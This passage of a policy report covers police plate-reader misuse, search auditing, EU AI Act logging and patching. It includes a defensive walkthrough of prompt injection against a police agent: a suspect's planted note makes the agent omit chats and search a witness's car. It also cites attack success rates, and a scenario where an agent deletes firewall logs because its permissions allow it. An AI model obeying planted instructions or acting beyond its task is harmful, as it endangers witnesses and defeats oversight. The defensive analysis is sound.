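Senior officers need the same limits. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief resigned over allegations that he had used the cameras to monitor his ex-wife and told other officers to track her. A chief who also administers the system can grant himself or herself any exception, so someone outside the department should approve changes to the chief's access.

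### Purposes and case numbers

Many systems prompt officers to type a reason for each search. The Institute for Justice obtained two years of records, covering 230,000 searches, in a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia. In almost a third of the searches, the stated reason was just "cj", "stolen" or "inv". One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la", and no supervisor had noticed.

In June 2025, Flock Safety introduced a tool that blocked searches if the stated reason broke state law. According to the civil liberties group ACLU (2026), officers found that it accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe". Since December 2025, users have had to choose an offence from a menu (Colwell, *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*). The menu makes the logs easier to analyse, but officers can still give a false offence just as easily.

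Filtering the search itself is also difficult. In the Dunwoody logs, the software blocked "crazy looking car" but ran "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" after showing a warning. Buyers should test the filter on searches that their own policies forbid.

By the end of 2026, Flock Safety will require a case code for every police search. Officers will be able to search without a code in an emergency, but an administrator will have to review the search. FOX 29's *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash* reports that the code is supposed to come from the police force's records system. EFF had already objected that officers can reuse a genuine case number for an improper search. Investigators in Sumter County, Florida, say a detective arrested in July 2026 did this to track her husband's ex-wife.

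Langley's announcement doesn't mention any check that the case exists or has anything to do with the plate. The software could look up the case number in the records system, confirm that the case is open and assigned to that officer, and see whether the plate appears in the file. It should refuse the search if the case number doesn't exist or belongs to a closed case. If only the plate is missing, it could run the search and notify a supervisor the same day, since a detective who has just interviewed a witness may not have written up the details. The records system can answer these queries with yes or no, so the supplier learns nothing else about the case.

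### Sharing and retention

A city that shares its data also has to trust other agencies' officers. Flock Safety's network has roughly 140,000 monthly police users, according to Hinds. If one user in 1,000 would look up a former partner, a town with 100 users would expect to have 0.1 such users, and the whole network 140. Most of the 140 would have no interest in that town, but if it shared its data, an officer elsewhere could look up a former partner who had moved there to get away from them.

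Cities don't always know who can access their camera data. In August 2026, Pflugerville, Texas, shut down and covered its cameras after a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access. Hinds reports that University of Washington researchers found the US Border Patrol had accessed data from at least 10 agencies in Washington state without their approval. The only three jurisdictions with no sign of federal access had restricted sharing to agencies within the state.

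A specification should require that sharing with outside agencies is off by default, that each permission has an expiry date and that the city receives a list of active permissions every month. Flock Safety's new offence filter will let a city accept outside searches for stolen vehicles, for example, while blocking those for immigration enforcement. The filter depends on the officer entering the true purpose of the search, and it can't stop a local officer from running a search as a favour to a federal agent.

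On August 13, 2026, Flock Safety cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, though existing customers keep their current periods unless they choose to change them. Langley says that over 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week. That figure excludes searches for a known plate, but in a separate statement quoted by the ACLU, the company puts the share at roughly 90% for all searches.

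Short retention periods protect people against a single search that reveals a month of their movements. They do much less against an officer who searches nine times a day and can see each journey soon after it happens. They can also deprive investigators of evidence. After the shooting at Brown University on December 13, 2025, police found that the suspect's car had passed their cameras 14 times since December 1, according to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026). A seven-day limit would have erased the records of the earliest passes, although one recent picture might have been enough to identify the car.

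The company addresses this problem with Evidence Mode, which keeps data longer when it belongs to an active case. The ACLU, which recommends 48-hour retention, would accept this if the feature preserves only results that police judge to be evidence, but fears it could preserve everything that anyone searches. A buyer can prevent this by requiring officers to select individual images and give each an expiry date.

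The contract also has to state the retention period. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Gioino that the seven-day figure is "just a recommendation". The Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general found an agreement under which Flock Safety was to keep all collected data for five years. The limit should cover the supplier's copies and backups, and sharing agreements should impose it on agencies that export the data.

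### Alerts on unusual searches

In April 2026, Flock Safety launched Audit Assistance, which flags patterns such as an officer searching for the same plate under several case numbers. Techlicious reports that the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credits it with exposing deputies who looked up people they had relationships with. More than a third of customers had adopted it by August, and the company will require all its police customers to do so by the end of the year. Flock will also suspend users whose searches meet its criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator has reviewed them.

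Even a simple rule would have caught some of the worst cases early. The software could, for example, flag any officer who searches for one plate more than ten times in seven days. The Haines City officer ran 86 searches in August 2025. If he spread them evenly, he would have passed that limit on the fourth day of the month, about a year before his supervisor learned of them. The Little Rock officer would also have passed it on the fourth day.

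The rule would also flag a detective following a suspect's car, so the reviewer needs to see the case file. It would miss an officer who checks on someone once a week, or who uses descriptions instead of a plate number. Other signals help to fill these gaps:

- **Changing reasons:** the officer gives different offences for the same vehicle, as in both Florida cases.
- **Few plates, many searches:** in Georgia, an account whose user state investigators accuse of misuse had run 691 searches for only 36 plates, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*.
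- **Personal connections:** the vehicle belongs to a colleague, a relative or someone with a protection order against the officer.
- **Protected vehicles:** any search for an undercover car or a protected witness's car goes straight to a reviewer, because a gang may need only one result.

Checking for personal connections requires holding sensitive information about officers' families. The reviewing body should keep this information, and neither supervisors nor the supplier should be able to browse it.

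Flock Safety cites recent arrests as evidence that the Audit Assistance tool works. The ACLU responds that nobody can tell whether it catches 95% of offenders or 5% without knowing how many there are, and that no independent evaluator has tested it. A police force can measure the detection rate by having an independent tester stage 100 patterns of misuse under authorised accounts, using the force's own vehicles, and record how many the tool flags and how quickly. The result applies only to the kinds of misuse the tester thought of, but it is much better evidence than a count of arrests.

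### Independent review

An alert achieves nothing if nobody reads it or if it goes to the offender's friend. Robert Frommer, a lawyer quoted by the Institute for Justice (2026), says the Norfolk lawsuit showed that understaffed departments can't review their own records effectively. Alerts about senior officers, at least, should go to a prosecutor, inspector general or similar body outside the department.

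Journalists and volunteers have often checked police search logs for misuse. In Pinellas County, Florida, and Georgetown, Indiana, reporters noticed unusual patterns in published search data, which led to investigations of officers. 404 Media reports that Flock Safety has severely cut the information in its audit logs and argues that a website publishing such data puts officers in danger. Publication carries some risk, because a suspect who finds his plate in a log learns that police are looking for him. Police could instead replace each plate number and officer's name with a random code that stays the same throughout the log. Outsiders could then see that one user searched for one vehicle 280 times in a month without learning whose it was. The code must not be a hash of the plate, because such hashes are easy to crack.

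EFF and the Institute for Justice want police to get a warrant before they search anyone's past journeys. Federal courts have disagreed about whether one is required. One ruled in Norfolk's favour in January 2026, while a judge in another case held that an officer's warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional, according to 404 Media. A warrant requires a judge's independent review before the search, when review can still prevent harm. Getting a warrant takes time, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies. The rule need not delay alerts about stolen cars, which don't require a search of past journeys.

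EFF (2026) points out that nothing stops Flock Safety from reversing its August changes if police customers start leaving for a competitor. A city that relies on these changes should write them into its contract. The contract should also require supplier staff to use named accounts and get approval each time they view live cameras. Sales demonstrations can use staged footage instead.

### What logs of face searches must contain

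Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. It sets four minimum requirements for remote biometric identification, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The table's right-hand column lists what else a misuse investigator might need.

| Article 12(3) requires | Worth adding to the contract |
|---|---|
| Start and end date and time of each use | User, device, case number and reason |
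| Reference database that the system checked | Version of the watchlist at that moment |
| Input data that led to a match | Input for every search an officer starts, even if nothing matched |
| People who verified the results | Each person's separate answer and its time |

If an officer searches an archive for his ex-girlfriend's face and finds no match, a log that meets only these four requirements could show just the time and the name of the database. For police in the EU, the Law Enforcement Directive partly fills this gap. Its Article 25 requires logs to show when and why someone consulted personal data and, as far as possible, who did so. Article 25 also covers plate readers, which Article 12 of the AI Act probably does not. Recording every input from live cameras would be excessive, because the log would store the faces of innocent passers-by.

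CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft standard prEN 18229-1, is meant to turn Article 12 into detailed requirements. It has separate clauses on the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people involved in review. The draft went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026 and does not yet give a presumption of conformity. Publication is planned for May 30, 2027.

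The draft defines "operational use" as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. A camera that runs for a week might therefore produce only one start time and one end time, which would not show individual searches. But the draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so a provider could log a missing second confirmation where two people must verify a match.

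If a possible harm is irreversible, the draft requires the provider to design the system so that logs last until someone can identify the harm and its cause. The AI Act generally requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. If Haines City had kept logs for only six months, it would have lost the records of at least 610 of the 717 searches before the officer spoke to his supervisor. Police should therefore keep search logs for several years, while still deleting plate readings quickly. They should also keep a copy of the logs that neither the department's administrators nor the supplier can alter.

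### How many searches to audit

Suppose that 0.1% of searches are improper and an auditor checks 300 at random. Each search has a 99.9% chance of being proper, so the chance that the sample includes at least one improper search is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

The auditor needs to check about 3,000 searches to raise that chance to 95%. At five minutes each, 300 checks take 25 hours and 3,000 take 250 hours. Norfolk averaged about 9,600 searches a month, so the auditor would be checking nearly a third of them.

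The auditor also has to recognise an improper search. A false entry such as "theft" looks normal unless someone opens the case file. If the auditor recognises only half of the improper searches, a sample of 300 searches has a 14% chance of exposing one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 6,000.

Random samples are particularly bad at finding repetition. Suppose a police force runs 10,000 searches a month, of which ten are improper, all by one officer for one plate. An auditor would need to see at least two of the ten to notice the repetition, and a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including that many. A program that counts searches for each combination of officer and plate can list all ten in seconds.

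Targeted checks find only the patterns somebody thought to look for, and officers may learn to avoid those patterns. Random checks can find other kinds of misuse and give a rough estimate of how common it is. If an auditor finds three improper searches in a sample of 3,000, the true rate is probably between 0.02% and 0.3%. A police force the size of Norfolk's could check 300 random searches a month, plus every emergency bypass, every search by supplier staff and every officer who exceeds the limit on searches for one plate. It should tell officers about the random checks, but not the exact limits that trigger targeted ones.

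## Limiting what language models and agents can be made to do

A suspect may be able to misuse a search tool without the account an officer would need, if a language model with permission to search reads a document he wrote. Text in the document can act as an instruction to the model, which is known as prompt injection. The risk grows as police and border agencies give language models more material to read and more databases to search.

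### What police and border agencies use now

Officers can already search camera footage by typing a description into tools such as Flock Safety's FreeForm. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a language model to translate and summarise tips from the public, according to the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 AI inventory. Police in England and Wales can use Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, under a national software agreement, according to the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026).

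Other tools are still on trial or in development. The British government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes PoliceAI, a national centre that started work in April 2026. Its first-year priorities include case-file assistants, rapid analysis of CCTV, and tools that help police find material they must disclose to the defence. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that pilots of the case-file tools begin in 2026 and a national rollout should follow in 2027. Tools for analysing data from mobile phones are being developed with the American company Palantir, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). The Home Office has also tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews, and discarded 9% of the summaries as faulty. Sainsbury's *AI and the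 police. Axon's phantom officers and a vanishing audit trail* (2026) reports that Australian law enforcement agencies have spent $400 million on tasers, cameras and cloud storage from the American company Axon, and that AI for writing police reports is next.

An agent is a language model that can call other software, such as a database search, and choose its next step based on the result. PoliceAI's priorities don't mention agents that query several databases by themselves. A supplier could turn a case-file assistant into such an agent simply by giving it permission to search.

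Some forces have already had problems with much simpler tools, even without an outside attacker. West Midlands Police used Copilot while preparing material on a proposed ban on visiting football fans, and its output described disorder at an earlier match that had never taken place. In Derbyshire, a detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly telling a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review. By late August 2026, the head of PoliceAI had told forces to pause some uses, including preparing court statements.

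### How text in a file becomes an instruction

When a detective asks a language model about a file, the model receives the developer's rules, the question and the file as one sequence of text. Developers train the model to follow the rules and the question and to treat the file only as information. This training creates a tendency, but the model has no barrier as firm as the one a programmer can build to stop a database from ever running a customer's name as a command. Suitably worded text in the file can therefore still change what the model does.

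A suspect can leave text meant to manipulate a language model in a document on his phone. A fraudster can put it on a web page that an investigator's agent will visit, and a driver can print it on a sign that a camera will film. The sign could work only if the model searching the footage can read words in images, as many current models can. A person checking the material may not know the language the text is written in. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 attacked web pages, most of them built around text planted on a live website. In about a quarter of the 38,675 pages, the planted text shared no language with the rest of the page.

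Suppose police seize the phone of a man who sells stolen vans. A detective asks an agent to summarise his messages and look up the vehicles they mention. Months earlier, the man saved a note that looks like a notice from police software. According to the note, his chats with one buyer are legally privileged and must stay out of any summary, and the case file must include the recent movements of a certain car. The car belongs to a former employee who is now a witness. The agent leaves out the chats with the buyer, searches for the car and adds a month of its locations to the case file. The defence may later receive part of that file.

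| Step | What goes wrong | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the note | The model treats the note as an instruction | A filter flags the note and sends it to a person |
| The agent writes the summary | The chats with the buyer are missing | The software lists every conversation that the summary doesn't cite |
| The agent prepares a search | It asks about a car that the detective never mentioned | The component that reads the phone cannot search, and the agent's account covers only vehicles the detective has added to the case |
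| The search waits for release | It looks like any other plate search | The detective has to approve it, and sees that the request came from the note |
| The results enter the file | The suspect could learn where the witness goes | The log shows an unexpected search, and a reviewer removes the results before disclosure |

Most of these safeguards protect the witness. Only the first two could restore the missing buyer, and the filter will sometimes fail.

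### How often the attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, which resembles the suspect's note, participants had to get an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

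The participants knew exactly which action they had to cause and could see the conversation so far, which gave them an advantage over most real attackers. But a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A suspect can't see how the police system responds to his note, but if the system runs on a commercial model, he can buy access to the same model and test the note there first.

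Chen and colleagues measured how much such practice helps. They tested seven models on 1,024 tasks, first using the planted text as they had found it. When an attack failed, an AI system used the target's response to rewrite the text, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded for four of the models. The last two columns separate rewritten attacks meant to change the model's answer from those meant to make it alter something, such as a file.

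| Model | Original text | After rewriting | Rewritten, to change an answer | Rewritten, to alter something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3% | 95% | 97% | 90% |

Even the two most resistant models gave wrong answers far more readily than they took wrong actions. For a police force, this suggests that an attack is more likely to produce a false summary than to delete a record. A plate search falls somewhere between the two, because it uses a tool but changes nothing.

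Newer models resist prompt injection better, but attackers can use newer models too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a test in which 16 AI agents worked on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes on what had worked and a total of up to 320 attempts per scenario. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant target, the attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% by the end. They succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in 99% against each of three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The choice of attacking model mattered a great deal, as none of the weaker Gemini models used as attackers got past Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts.

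The attacks were easier in this experiment because Google had switched off the filters that normally surround its models, and because the attackers only had to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's vital signs while booking a tutoring session. A model is less likely to refuse a harmless action than a theft. The use of harmless actions also makes the experiment more relevant to police work, where a plate search or a missing chat looks harmless too. In a smaller test with the filters on and a more conventional set of tasks, a version of the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

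These experiments used text and web pages, so they don't show how often an attack using a sign in front of a street camera would work. A police force that buys video search should test this with printed signs and its own cameras.

### Filters and attackers who adapt

A filter checks material for planted instructions before the main model sees it. Chen and colleagues tested general-purpose models as filters, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A small detector they trained for the task wrongly flagged 1% to 7%, depending on the page format. It cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models. On screenshots, the detector wrongly flagged 6%, compared with 28% for the most accurate of the four general-purpose models tested.

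If the 6% rate held for a seized phone with 20,000 pictures, the filter would raise about 1,200 false alarms, which would take 20 hours to check at a minute each. The real figure could be much lower, because most photographs contain no writing. A person has to read every flagged file. If police discarded these files instead, as a web browser might, a suspect could hide an incriminating message by adding a planted instruction to it.

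The filter should also be separate from the model that does the work. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model recognised the attack when asked to look for one in a separate test. A supplier's claim that its model can spot prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that the model will resist it while summarising a file.

Published defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt. Kurakin and colleagues recount how researchers in 2025 revised their attacks to get past 12 defences, raising the attack success rate from nearly 0% to over 90%. A newer defence, *SIEVE* (2025), did better in its own test. When an AI attacker that knew SIEVE's rules rewrote each attack once, the success rate rose only from 5.9% to 7.5%. However, allowing one rewrite is a weaker test than allowing 320 attempts. The protected agent completed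 38% of its legitimate tasks under the rewritten attack, down from 44% under the standard one.

*AutoPI* (2026) recommends testing with an attacker that tries as hard as it can, and reporting the number of attempts behind each success rate. A police specification could ask an independent tester to plant instructions in 100 invented case files, with the supplier's filters on and up to 300 attempts per file. The tester would report wrong summaries and searches outside the case separately, after 1, 25, 150 and 300 attempts. The buyer may have to tolerate some wrong summaries at 300 attempts, since no current model prevents them all. But it can require that no search outside the case is completed, because ordinary software can block these searches whatever the model requests.

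### What to require and what it costs

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint advice on AI agents on May 1, 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. An agent that reads seized phones and searches police databases falls outside that advice. The advice isn't binding, but a force that goes ahead should have to record its reasons. It could also let the model summarise and leave the database searches to the detective, which would add a few minutes to each search but prevent the worst outcome in the example.

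A force that still wants an agent should start by treating all case material as untrusted. This includes tips, web pages, witness statements and files from other forces, as well as summaries by other AI tools, which can pass along a planted instruction. The main drawback is time spent on false alarms.

The six agencies also recommend separating the components that read from those that act. In a strict version, one model reads the phone but has no tools, and passes on only fixed fields such as names, dates and plate numbers. Another component runs the searches and never receives the suspect's words. The note's request for a car's movements would stop at the first model. But the suspect could still mention the witness's plate in an ordinary message about vans, and the first model would pass it to the search as a plate number. This design also makes the agent less flexible, because it cannot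 follow a lead that fits none of the fields. CaMeL, a research design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, completed 77% of a standard set of tasks in its developers' tests, compared with 84% for an agent without it.

Narrow database permissions deal with the plate in the ordinary message. The agent can search only for people and vehicles that the detective has added to the case, and it loses all access when the case closes. The database has to check these permissions at every query. In one scenario in the joint advice, an agent kept relying on permissions from start-up, which let an intruder use functions that should have needed fresh approval. The agent also needs its own account so that the log distinguishes its searches from the detective's. The disadvantage of narrow permissions is that the agent can't discover an unknown accomplice by itself. It has to propose the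 name and wait for the detective to add it.

Human approval works only if people have few enough requests to read them properly. If an agent runs 40 searches per case and each approval takes half a minute, a detective spends 20 minutes approving them and probably stops reading well before the end. If only three of the searches concern someone new to the case, approving just those takes 90 seconds. A specification could require approval only for searches on people or vehicles new to the case, and for exports, watchlist changes and messages to anyone outside the force. The screen should show the exact query and the document that prompted it. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute because the model may generate it afterwards without any reliable record of how it reached the answer, as Police Professional points out.

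The joint advice suggests having several agents approve actions of moderate importance and adding a person when the stakes are high. Approval by agents alone is faster, but the same text can mislead two models. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and across several families of models. A second model's approval is therefore a weak safeguard for a search of a witness's movements.

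These limits on searching don't improve the summary. Improving it requires giving each claim a link that opens the exact passage it came from. A link would have exposed the invented football match immediately, because there was no report to open. Checking takes time, which is the trade-off Police Professional describes. If a summary makes 60 claims and each takes a minute to check, a detective spends an hour checking it, which still saves five hours if the full file takes six to read. Skimming the summary to see whether it looks reasonable saves more time but is almost worthless as a check.

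Links reveal false claims but not omissions. In the example, the summary could leave out the buyer even if every sentence were accurate and properly linked. The software should therefore list the conversations the summary doesn't cite, with the number of messages in each, and the detective should look through the longest ones. A person should read the important conversations in full before any decision to charge or release someone.

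The last requirement is a record of everything the agent does: the officer's request, the version of the model, the documents it opened, each search and its result, and each approval. Keeping this record barely slows the agent. A defence lawyer can use it to ask what the officer told the software to write, which is the central question in the Derbyshire case. Reading the record is harder, since the six agencies warn that agents' logs are long and repetitive, and Dziemian and colleagues consider them too complex for users to inspect effectively. Simple rules can do most of the checking, such as flagging any search for a person or vehicle that the detective never added. The agent must not be able to edit the log. In one of the agencies' scenarios, somebody asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

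### Why Article 15 fits agents poorly

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist manipulation by outsiders, and names poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this list suits agents badly. Each item involves tampering with data, a model or an input at a particular point, but an agent can also do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. For example, it might run 30 permitted plate searches over a month, each with a plausible reason, that together show where a witness lives, works and spends the weekend.

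They make a similar point about accuracy. Article 15 requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, which assumes that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That is easy when the system reads number plates but hard when it summarises a case, because two good detectives would summarise the contents of the same phone differently. The robustness requirement suits agents better, but the article ties it mainly to technical faults and remedies such as backup systems.

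The criticism is stronger for long sequences of actions than for a single planted note. Article 15's list isn't exhaustive, and it names inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which arguably include the note. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves accept that the article is broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation. The draft standard meant to support it, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282, adds little detail, covering the threats to generative AI in a single clause of about a page at most.

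Article 9 of the Act partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. After so many published experiments, a provider would struggle to argue that a planted instruction in a suspect's file was unforeseeable. Providers must also tell deployers about known circumstances that could affect the system's security. Gardhouse and colleagues see two limits. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, and a provider that builds on another company's model depends on what that company discloses.

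These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a tool that only shortens documents probably isn't one. General-purpose assistants may be harder to exclude, because draft European Commission guidelines from May 2026 treat them as high-risk unless the provider explicitly rules out high-risk uses in all the relevant material. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the rest of the material suggests otherwise. If a police force becomes the provider by adapting an assistant to judge evidence, the 2026 amendments require the original supplier to help with documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that the product must not be adapted this way.

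The police force decides which databases an agent can reach, yet the Act gives it only light duties as a deployer. This concerns Gardhouse and colleagues because the deployer may have the most control over an agent in use. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, so a force buying such a system can require the supplier to list in those instructions every tool the agent may use, the widest permissions it may have and the actions that need approval. A force that later gave the agent wider access would then be breaking the law as well as its own policy.

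## Monitoring, updating and keeping the service running

A system can pass every test before launch and still get worse within months. Trees grow in front of cameras, the supplier retrains its model, and researchers publish flaws in software that looked safe when the buyer chose it. The organisation running the system has to notice these changes, work out which are attacks, and keep working while somebody fixes the cause.

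### Telling an attack from bad weather

ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), the voluntary European baseline for AI security, requires operators to log what the system and its users do. It only recommends analysing those logs for drift, poisoning or security breaches, so a contract or internal policy has to make the analysis mandatory.

Hospitals face a similar problem with medical AI. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, mentions tracking changes in the input data, the patients and the system's outputs. For a number plate reader, the equivalents are image quality, the traffic and the plate readings.

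Comparing neighbouring cameras is a good first step in telling the effects of weather and light from those of a knocked camera. Rain, fog and low sun affect all the cameras along a road at about the same time, and the readings recover when conditions improve. A knocked camera usually gets worse alone, and comparing its view with a stored picture of the same scene will show the tilt.

| Change | Probably ordinary if | Suspicious if |
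|---|---|---|
| More unreadable plates | Nearby cameras show the same rise in the rain | A few vehicles account for most of the rise |
| Lower confidence at one camera | The view has tilted or the lens is dirty | The view is normal but the software differs from the signed version |
| Hardly any readings | Road sensors also show little traffic | Road sensors show normal traffic |
| Fewer alerts | Police have removed many old watchlist entries | A police test car on the watchlist no longer triggers one |
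| More data leaving a camera | An outage has just ended and stored images are uploading | The data is going to an unfamiliar address |

The operator can run the same few hundred stored pictures through the system every night to separate changes in the system from changes on the road. Weather and traffic can't affect these pictures, so if the answers change, something has altered the model, its settings or the computer.

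A camera's daily total of unreadable plates is a poor way to detect a single evader. A camera that sees 2,400 vehicles a day and normally fails to read 4% of the plates will record about 96 failures, and chance alone typically moves that number by about ten. An alarm set at 125 would go off by chance roughly once in two years at one camera, but every two or three days somewhere in a network of 300. Real traffic varies more than this, so the operator should base the limit on each camera's own records. A wet day that raises the failure rate to 10% produces 240 unreadable plates, while a thief who drives past twice with a printed rim around his plate adds two. To find him, software has to look for repetition, such as a grey van of the same make passing the same cameras several times a week without a readable plate.

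An intruder who only wants to watch also won't show up in recognition figures. Whoever copied images from Tehran's traffic cameras, for instance, needed those cameras to work well. Network records are more likely to contain evidence of such a break-in.

### Testing a new version and going back to the old one

Under ETSI's standard, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. This is a recommendation, but a contract can make it compulsory. An update can introduce poisoned data, and even one that hasn't been tampered with can make the system worse for some users.

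Suppose 80% of a plate reader's traffic passes by day and 20% at night. The old version reads 96.5% of plates correctly by day and 94% at night, or 96% overall. The new version reads 98.5% by day and 90% at night, or 96.8% overall. The supplier can truthfully advertise an improvement, but a force that looks for stolen cars mostly at night will get two-thirds more errors during those hours. One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training chapter on AI systems that process personal data, lists preventing it as one aim of retraining.

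A police force can compare the old and new versions by running both on the same traffic for a week. If they disagree on 500 of 100,000 readings, a person has to examine only those 500 pictures to learn which version was right. This won't reveal errors that both versions make, so the force still needs its own labelled test images. It can then install the new version on a few cameras before the rest.

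Face recognition is harder to update. Each version of the software turns a face into a list of numbers, and it usually can't compare its lists with those from another version. The agency therefore has to convert every photograph on the watchlist again, which requires the original photographs. It should keep the old lists until it is sure that it won't return to the old version. It also has to set the match threshold again, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in the new version.

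Rollback protection blocks outdated system software. If the model and the system software come in one package, it may also prevent the operator from restoring an earlier model. The supplier should deliver them separately and sign a short list of earlier models that the camera may still accept. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". A force can test this by timing a return to the previous version on a few cameras, once before launch and then every year.

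### How fast to patch

Fixes to ordinary software are usually more urgent than new models, because a published fix also helps attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed and work out how to attack devices that still run the old one. AI is making this faster.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April. Using about fifteen benchmarks combined, it estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend at turning known flaws into working attacks, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding unknown flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations published 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, but they had also started spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked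 program, the model found only one minor flaw.

The ability to exploit known flaws matters more to a camera owner who is slow to patch, because the attacker doesn't have to find a new one. Getting from a camera into a police database also takes several steps in a row, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI concluded that wide access to such abilities would require much faster patching. In July the European Commission warned that open-source models were narrowing the gap with the leading ones, which would give criminals more access.

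None of this measures how many days pass between the publication of a flaw in a camera and its first use by a criminal. Any deadline is therefore a judgement. A reasonable first version, counted from the day the flaw becomes public, might be:

| Flaw | Reduce the danger | Install the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers already use it, or it is serious and strangers can reach the device over the internet | Same day | 3 days |
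| Serious, but only on a closed network | 3 days | 14 days |
| Needs physical access to a roadside device | 14 days | 30 days |
| Minor | No separate step | Next regular update |

Reducing the danger might mean blocking a connection or switching off a function until the fix is ready. Three days leaves little time for testing, but a security fix that doesn't change the model needs only a test on the stored pictures and a short trial on a few cameras. A bad fix could still disable the network, which is another reason to install fixes in stages. ETSI requires developers to have a contingency plan for systems they can no longer update. A camera like Flock Safety's, which runs an operating system that Google no longer supports, needs one from the day of purchase.

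### Slow repairs at the Schengen Information System

The Schengen Information System (SIS) is mainly a database, holding Europe's shared alerts on wanted people and stolen vehicles, but AI matching depends on it. Software that compares a traveller's fingerprints or a passing car's plate with SIS can't find a match if an intruder has deleted the alert.

In 2025, SIS held 94.6 million alerts and handled 17.7 billion searches, according to the *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system. Only 0.07% of the searches used biometrics, but that is still about 12 million.

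In July 2025, Bloomberg and the investigative non-profit Lighthouse Reports revealed the findings of a confidential 2024 audit by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data. The audit found thousands of security problems of "high" severity and an "excessive number" of accounts with administrator access to the database, according to Bloomberg's *EU Border Software Vulnerable to Hacks, Confidential Reports Warn* (2025). The number of security problems may sound worse than it was, since a scanner can count one outdated component again on every server that runs it. The finding about administrator accounts is easier to interpret, because some of those accounts might allow an intruder or a bribed employee to change alerts.

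The fullest English account of the repairs is heise online's *EU border system SIS II with numerous security gaps*. Sopra Steria, the French contractor that developed and maintained SIS, took between eight months and five and a half years to fix problems that eu-LISA had reported. Its contract required it to fix flaws rated critical or high within two months of a patch's release. If that deadline applied to all these problems, even the quickest repair took four times as long as the contract allowed. The audit also found that 69 people who did not work directly for the EU had access without the necessary security clearance.

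In 2022, Sopra Steria wanted an extra €19,000 to fix some of the flaws. eu-LISA answered that the monthly maintenance fee of €519,000 to €619,000 already covered the work.

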